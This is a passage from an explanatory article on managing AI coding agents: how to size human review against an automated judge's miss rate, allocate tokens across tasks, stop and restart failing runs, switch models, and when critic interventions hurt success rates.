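A forecast can supply the inherent risk for each task. The control risk is easier to get wrong, because judges with the same accuracy can miss different shares of the failures. The two judges described earlier were each right about 80 of 100 runs, 20 of which had failed. The judge with independent errors passed 4 failures, a control risk of 20%, and the judge with correlated errors passed 12, a control risk of 60%. Suppose a company wants at most 2% of tasks to end as unnoticed failures. Human review can then miss at most 0.02/(0.2 × 0.2), or 50%, of the failures that the independent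 judge passes, but only 0.02/(0.2 × 0.6), or 17%, of those that the correlated judge passes. A reviewer who recognizes every failure would have to read half of the runs approved by the independent judge and 83% of those approved by the correlated judge.

The company therefore has to measure the judge's miss rate on runs that failed before using that rate in the formula. The PCAOB similarly requires auditors to test controls before assuming that control risk is below the maximum. For an untested judge, the maximum is a 100% miss rate, so its approval does not lower the estimated risk that a run failed.

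Failures that get past a judge are probably more convincing than average, so a human reviewer who catches 90% of ordinary failures may catch a smaller share of these.

### Rare but costly failures

Choosing which runs to review requires considering the cost of a failure as well as its probability. If a run fails with probability $p$ and the failure costs $c$, the expected loss is $pc$. A formatting task with a 50% chance of a failure that would cost $20 to repair has an expected loss of $10. A batch of payments with a 2% chance of a $5,000 error has an expected loss of $100. A reviewer with time for only one should review the payments, even though the formatting task is 25 times as likely to fail.

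*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which studies how to insure agents' work, applies this idea to coding runs. Experts reviewed 300 runs and rated the priority for human review as high for 59, medium for 93 and low for 148. 117 of the runs were classed as high-risk, so at least 58 high-risk runs didn't get a high review priority. The experts' labels matched the paper's fixed rule for classing risk 92.7% of the time. This is weak evidence that the rule is right, because the second expert checked suggested labels instead of labelling the runs from scratch, and nobody compared the ratings with real losses.

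According to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, auditors should examine items individually when they can't justify the risk of sampling, for example because an error in a single item could exceed the total error they can tolerate. For an agent, these items might be large payments or deletions of customer data. A company can have a person approve all of them, ideally before the agent acts, and use forecasts to decide which of the remaining tasks to review.

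The company should also read a few unflagged tasks. If the reviewer in the earlier example used 5 of the 30 places for randomly chosen unflagged tasks, they would find about two fewer failures in that batch. But over many batches, these random picks would show whether unflagged tasks really fail about 9% of the time. If they fail more often, the company should revise its forecasts, as the PCAOB tells auditors to revise their risk assessments when a sample contains more errors than expected.

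### Spending compute across tasks

Differences between tasks are also useful when compute is scarce. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs. At each turn, a policy picks a task and draws one of the agent's recorded runs of that task at random. The tokens used in that run count against a token limit, and the policy receives the run's outcome. Solved tasks leave the pool, and the score is the number of tasks solved before the tokens run out.

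One policy, round-robin, takes the tasks in turn. A second ranks them once, by a different model's success rate on each task divided by the task's average cost. Thompson sampling, an adaptive policy, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each task. The range can start from another model's results, and it narrows as new results arrive. At each turn, the policy draws a random value from every range, divides it by the task's average cost, and attempts the task with the highest ratio. It still tries some tasks with few results because their ranges are wide.

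With 2 million tokens for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 500 SWE-bench tasks, the results were:

| Policy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Round-robin | 53.0 |
| Adaptive allocation | 162.0 |
| Fixed ranking from another model | 166.6 |
| Oracle that knows the agent's true success rates | 172.9 |

Choosing tasks well led to about three times as many being solved for the same number of tokens. The fixed ranking worked because the two models, Qwen3.6 and Laguna-XS.2, tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks (their success rates had a correlation of 0.86). On the SWE-rebench tasks, the other results came from older Llama models in a different scaffold. Starting from those results led to 46.1 tasks being solved, fewer than the 52.5 solved when starting with no information.

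These gains are probably larger than a user would see. The policies used each task's average token use, calculated in advance from the complete set of runs. Round-robin didn't use this information, so some of the gain comes from choosing tasks that need few tokens rather than from predicting failure. The policies also had access to whether each attempt had succeeded as soon as it ended. The budget of 2 million tokens was only 4,000 per task, so even the best policy left most of the 500 tasks unsolved. These policies suit someone who wants to solve as many tasks as possible, but not someone who needs a particular hard task done.

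### Stopping a run

Stopping a run frees tokens for other work but discards the agent's progress. Suppose a fresh attempt at another task uses 50,000 tokens and succeeds 40% of the time, an average of 0.8 successes per 100,000 tokens. If the current run needs another 20,000 tokens, finishing it is the better use of tokens as long as its chance of success is above 16%. Stopping it would therefore make sense only if a monitor with well-calibrated probabilities put the chance of failure at 84% or more.

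In general, if the current run has a chance $q$ of success and needs $c$ more tokens, and a fresh attempt has a chance $q'$ and costs $c'$, then stopping pays when

$$\frac{q}{c} < \frac{q'}{c'}.$$

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested stopping on Laguna-XS.2's runs, using the rebuilt automaton as a monitor to score each run after five turns. They tuned its threshold on 250 tasks and replayed the other 250. With the monitor added, adaptive allocation solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The monitor without allocation solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation did, and no more than round-robin did.

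They then replaced the automaton with simulated monitors whose within-task AUROC they could set. Stopping runs began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. When the monitor's errors were concentrated on harder tasks, the required AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00. The early monitors they tested had scored 0.50 to 0.55. Precog-RM's scores of 0.78 to 0.95 overlap with the required range, but they come from complete runs, when stopping can no longer save any tokens.

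A tight token budget probably requires a better monitor, because most of the tasks chosen are then ones that need few tokens and that the agent usually solves. Few of those runs fail, so a larger share of the alarms are false. On the SWE-rebench runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens and became useful only at 25 million.

These thresholds depend on the tasks, the budget and what else the tokens could be used for. They don't apply to someone who runs every task once and only wants to spend less. FailFast, the small monitor from Wang and colleagues, is designed for that situation.

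### How FailFast decides

FailFast is a fine-tuned Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the issue text, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code. Wang and colleagues trained it on runs by Qwen3.6-27B, which attempted each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks 11 times. They used 350 tasks for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. The training combines three signals:

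- The final outcome of the run, as in most predictors of this kind.
- Progress on the tests. Wang and colleagues replayed each run's commands, extracted the patch as it stood after each step, and measured the share of FAIL_TO_PASS tests that it passed. FailFast learns to estimate this share from the text alone.
- Pairs of prefixes from a successful and a failed run of the same task, cut at a similar point. FailFast learns to score the successful one higher.

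With $s$ as the model's success score, $y$ as the outcome, $\hat a$ and $g$ as the estimated and measured progress, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ as the scores of a successful and a failed prefix, the quantity it minimizes is

$$\text{BCE}(s, y) + 0.5\,\text{BCE}(\hat a, g) - 0.25 \log \sigma(s_+ - s_-).$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the negative of the log score. The last term is the most relevant to bad runs, because it compares runs of the same task. But Wang and colleagues don't report a within-task AUROC, so it isn't clear how much this term helps.

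FailFast raises no alarm in the first 20 steps of a run, which can last up to 100. After that, it needs several votes for failure before it stops the run. With the threshold set to stop about 5% of successful runs, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens on four agents, including one that uses Gemini 3 Flash.

The 20.4% saving is for Qwen3.6-27B, where the published rates imply that FailFast stopped 67 of 500 test runs. Of these, 51 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded, so the agent's success rate would drop by about three percentage points. That may be acceptable in exchange for using a fifth fewer tokens. But a rule based only on the number of steps taken saved 11.4% at the same setting, so more than half of the saving doesn't require a language model. Wang and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using the test runs, although they report that a stricter procedure gave nearly identical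 results.

### Retrying with the old edits

A stopped run can still contain useful work. RestartSmart, the other half of the system, lets the agent finish its current edit, saves the changes and restarts the same model with a clean copy of the code. Instead of the old conversation, the new run gets a tool that can display, apply or remove the old edits. The edits are not applied at first, and the instructions warn that they may be wrong and tell the agent to reproduce the bug before trying them. Wang and colleagues chose this design because a written summary of the failed attempt tended to make the new run repeat the same mistakes.

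For retries they used a looser threshold, set to stop about 25% of successful runs, because the strict one stopped too few runs to matter. Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%. A cold restart, which discards the old edits, reached only 66.8%. Of the 194 runs that FailFast stopped, 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

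| | With the old edits | Cold restart |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the retry fixed | 33 of 114 | 23 of 114 |
| Successes that the retry lost | 7 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Net gain in solved tasks | 26 | 1 |
| Extra tokens compared with one ordinary run | 43.8% | 18.2% |

The old edits helped more by preventing losses from false alarms (15) than by adding fixes (10). The system lost 8.8% of the would-be successes when it let the agent finish its edit, compared with 18.8% when it stopped the run at the moment of the alarm.

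FailFast seems to have flagged mainly tasks that this agent usually fails. Cold restarts succeeded on 73% of the runs it had stopped wrongly, but on only 20% of those it had stopped correctly. If most correct alarms had marked bad runs of tasks the agent can usually complete, restarting would have fixed many more of them.

The same method raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 48.2% to 52.0% and Gemma4-31B's from 62.2% to 65.2%. Cold restarts reached 49.8% and 63.6%. For these two agents, the advantage over a cold restart could be due to chance. All the significance tests treat the 500 test runs as independent, but the runs come from only 100 tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported. The retry with old edits also used more tokens than a cold restart, and a second attempt after the cold restart might have closed some of the gap.

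### Which failures a retry can fix

Shi and Assunção use a simple model to explain why a predictor can flag the wrong runs to retry. If an agent attempts 100 easy tasks that it solves 90% of the time and 100 hard ones that it solves 10% of the time, it will fail about 10 easy tasks and 90 hard ones. A predictor that recognizes only difficulty flags the 90 failures on hard tasks, and retrying them fixes 9. Retrying the 10 failures on easy tasks would also fix 9, with a ninth as many retries.

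This predictor has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. It would be excellent for choosing what people review but is close to useless for choosing what to retry.

The toy example exaggerates, since real tasks don't fall into two groups, but it is consistent with the small benefit of cold restarts. It also suggests that the task forecast can help decide what to do after a test or reviewer has confirmed a failure, because a retry is more promising on a task that was predicted to be easy than on one predicted to be hard.

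### Switching to another model

The usual argument for switching models is that each one solves some tasks that the others fail. In Shi and Assunção's main data, the best of the seven models solved 76.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while 86.8% were solved by at least one of the seven. The 10-point gap looks like the possible gain from sending each task to the right model.

Most of the gap could be luck. Suppose model A solves every task with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6. At least one of them succeeds 88% of the time, 18 points more than A alone, even though A is the better choice for every task. With two runs of A, at least one would succeed 91% of the time. When Shi and Assunção simulated models that differed only in overall ability, they got gaps about as large as the real one.

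They then measured what switching gains in practice:

| Strategy | Gain in success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the model that did better on earlier runs of the same task | +0.09 points | −0.36 to 0.63 |
| Use a predictor to choose the model for a new task | +0.41 points | −1.83 to 2.85 |
| Send every failure to one fixed second model | +6.91 points | 4.67 to 9.15 |

The large gain comes from making a second attempt rather than from matching models to tasks, and it requires knowing exactly which runs failed. With an imperfect detector, some failures would not be retried, and some successful work might be replaced by a failure. Switching among these seven models would not help with 45% of the failures, because they occurred on 64 tasks that none of the models solved.

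Some models have particular strengths. In repeated runs of two Llama models, when the weaker model did better on a task in one half of the runs, it also did better in the other half 44% of the time, compared with 19% expected by chance. But this affected only about 15 of 522 tasks. The predictor in the table used only simple features of the issue text, so a better one might find more of these strengths. Until then, a forecast that a task is hard is a reason to use a model that is stronger overall, if one is available and worth the price.

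### When interrupting does more harm than good

A monitor can also step in while the agent keeps working, for example by warning it or undoing its last action. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition for when this helps. Run the same tasks with and without the intervention, and define:

- $p$, the share of tasks that fail without the intervention.
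- $r$, the recovery rate, which is the share of those failures that become successes.
- $d$, the disruption rate, which is the share of the original successes that become failures.

The intervention gains $pr$ and loses $(1-p)d$, so the change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = pr - (1-p)d.$$

This is positive when $pr + pd > d$, or

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In a pilot on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Vasudev and colleagues measured $p = 0.89$, $r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.56$. The threshold is 0.56/0.68, or 0.82, which is below the failure rate of 0.89. The change in success rate is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The intervention helps even though it disrupts more than half of the successes, because the agent rarely succeeds without it. If the agent failed only 40% of its tasks and the other two rates stayed the same, the change would be 0.40 ×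 0.12 − 0.60 × 0.56, a loss of about 29 points.

The condition also explains the results of restarting. In Wang and colleagues' test, 33.4% of runs failed without a restart. Cold restarts recovered 13.8% of failures and disrupted 6.6% of successes, which gives a threshold of 32.4%. The failure rate was just above that, so cold restarts recovered only slightly more runs than they disrupted. Restarts with the old edits recovered 19.8% of failures and disrupted 2.1% of successes, which lowered the threshold to 9.6%. Reducing disruption made restarting worthwhile for agents that usually succeed.

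However, $r$ and $d$ reflect chance as well as the agent's response to being interrupted. If an agent had an 11% chance of success on every task, running every task again would "recover" 11% of the failures and "disrupt" 89% of the successes, with no net change. Some of the 56% disruption on ALFWorld is probably this kind of noise. The net change is still a fair measure, but the 40% example is only an illustration, because it applies $r$ and $d$ to an agent with a different failure rate.

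### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic, also based on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, to predict failure from steps of HotpotQA and GAIA runs. When its predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, up to three times per run. The critic's AUROC on test data was 0.94.

These are the success rates of three agents on 100 HotpotQA questions. The last two columns are ceilings. One assumes that the system undoes actions only in runs that would otherwise fail, and the other that it makes two complete attempts and always picks the better one:

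| Agent | No critic | Best version with critic | Perfect timing | Perfect choice of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

The critic helped none of them, and it cut MiniMax's success rate by about 26 points. MiniMax often ran out of steps, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Qwen sometimes failed in the same way. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, it identified the answer at once, but the critic objected. The agent began to search, the critic objected again, and the run ended without an answer.

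Vasudev and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction isn't enough, because the agent also has to cope with the correction. Even perfect timing would have added only 4 to 8 points, which supports their conclusion. But the critic was probably much less accurate in use than its score of 0.94 suggests. Its 1,372 test samples came from just 21 tasks, and samples from the same run share an outcome. The score is also pooled, so much of it may come from recognizing hard questions.

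In one set of 100 questions, Qwen solved 58 without the critic. When the critic was added, it intervened at least three times in 78 runs, so at least 36 of those runs must have been on questions that Qwen could solve alone. Undoing actions at random, equally often, gave a success rate of 49.0%, compared with 51.0% for the critic. Every intervention threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 left Qwen below its original success rate of 57%.

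A larger critic didn't help either. The best 14-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.927. Wang and colleagues also found that a 4-billion-parameter monitor caught no more failures overall than the smaller one. In both cases, more varied training tasks may matter more than size.

All the disrupted runs that Vasudev and colleagues examined had been correct within the first two steps, and forbidding interventions that early recovered two to three points. FailFast's 20-step silence serves a similar purpose. More detailed feedback was riskier. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation for each warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without a critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

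### Testing an intervention before using it

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention, then using the intervention only if the failure rate is clearly above the threshold. A pilot of this size can reveal a large drop in performance. On 50 tasks, a drop like MiniMax's would reduce successes from about 32 to 19.

It is much less reliable for confirming a small benefit. The ALFWorld pilot reported a gain of 4.7 points. The formula gives 4.5, but the two figures necessarily agree closely because they come from the same runs. The published rates are consistent with about 150 runs in which 16 failures became successes and 9 successes became failures, a split that could easily be due to chance.

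In the larger test on 202 tasks, undoing actions raised the success rate from 5.8% to 7.9%, and warnings raised it to 8.6%. With the pilot's recovery and disruption rates, the formula would have predicted a gain of about 8 points, which is in the right direction but far too large.
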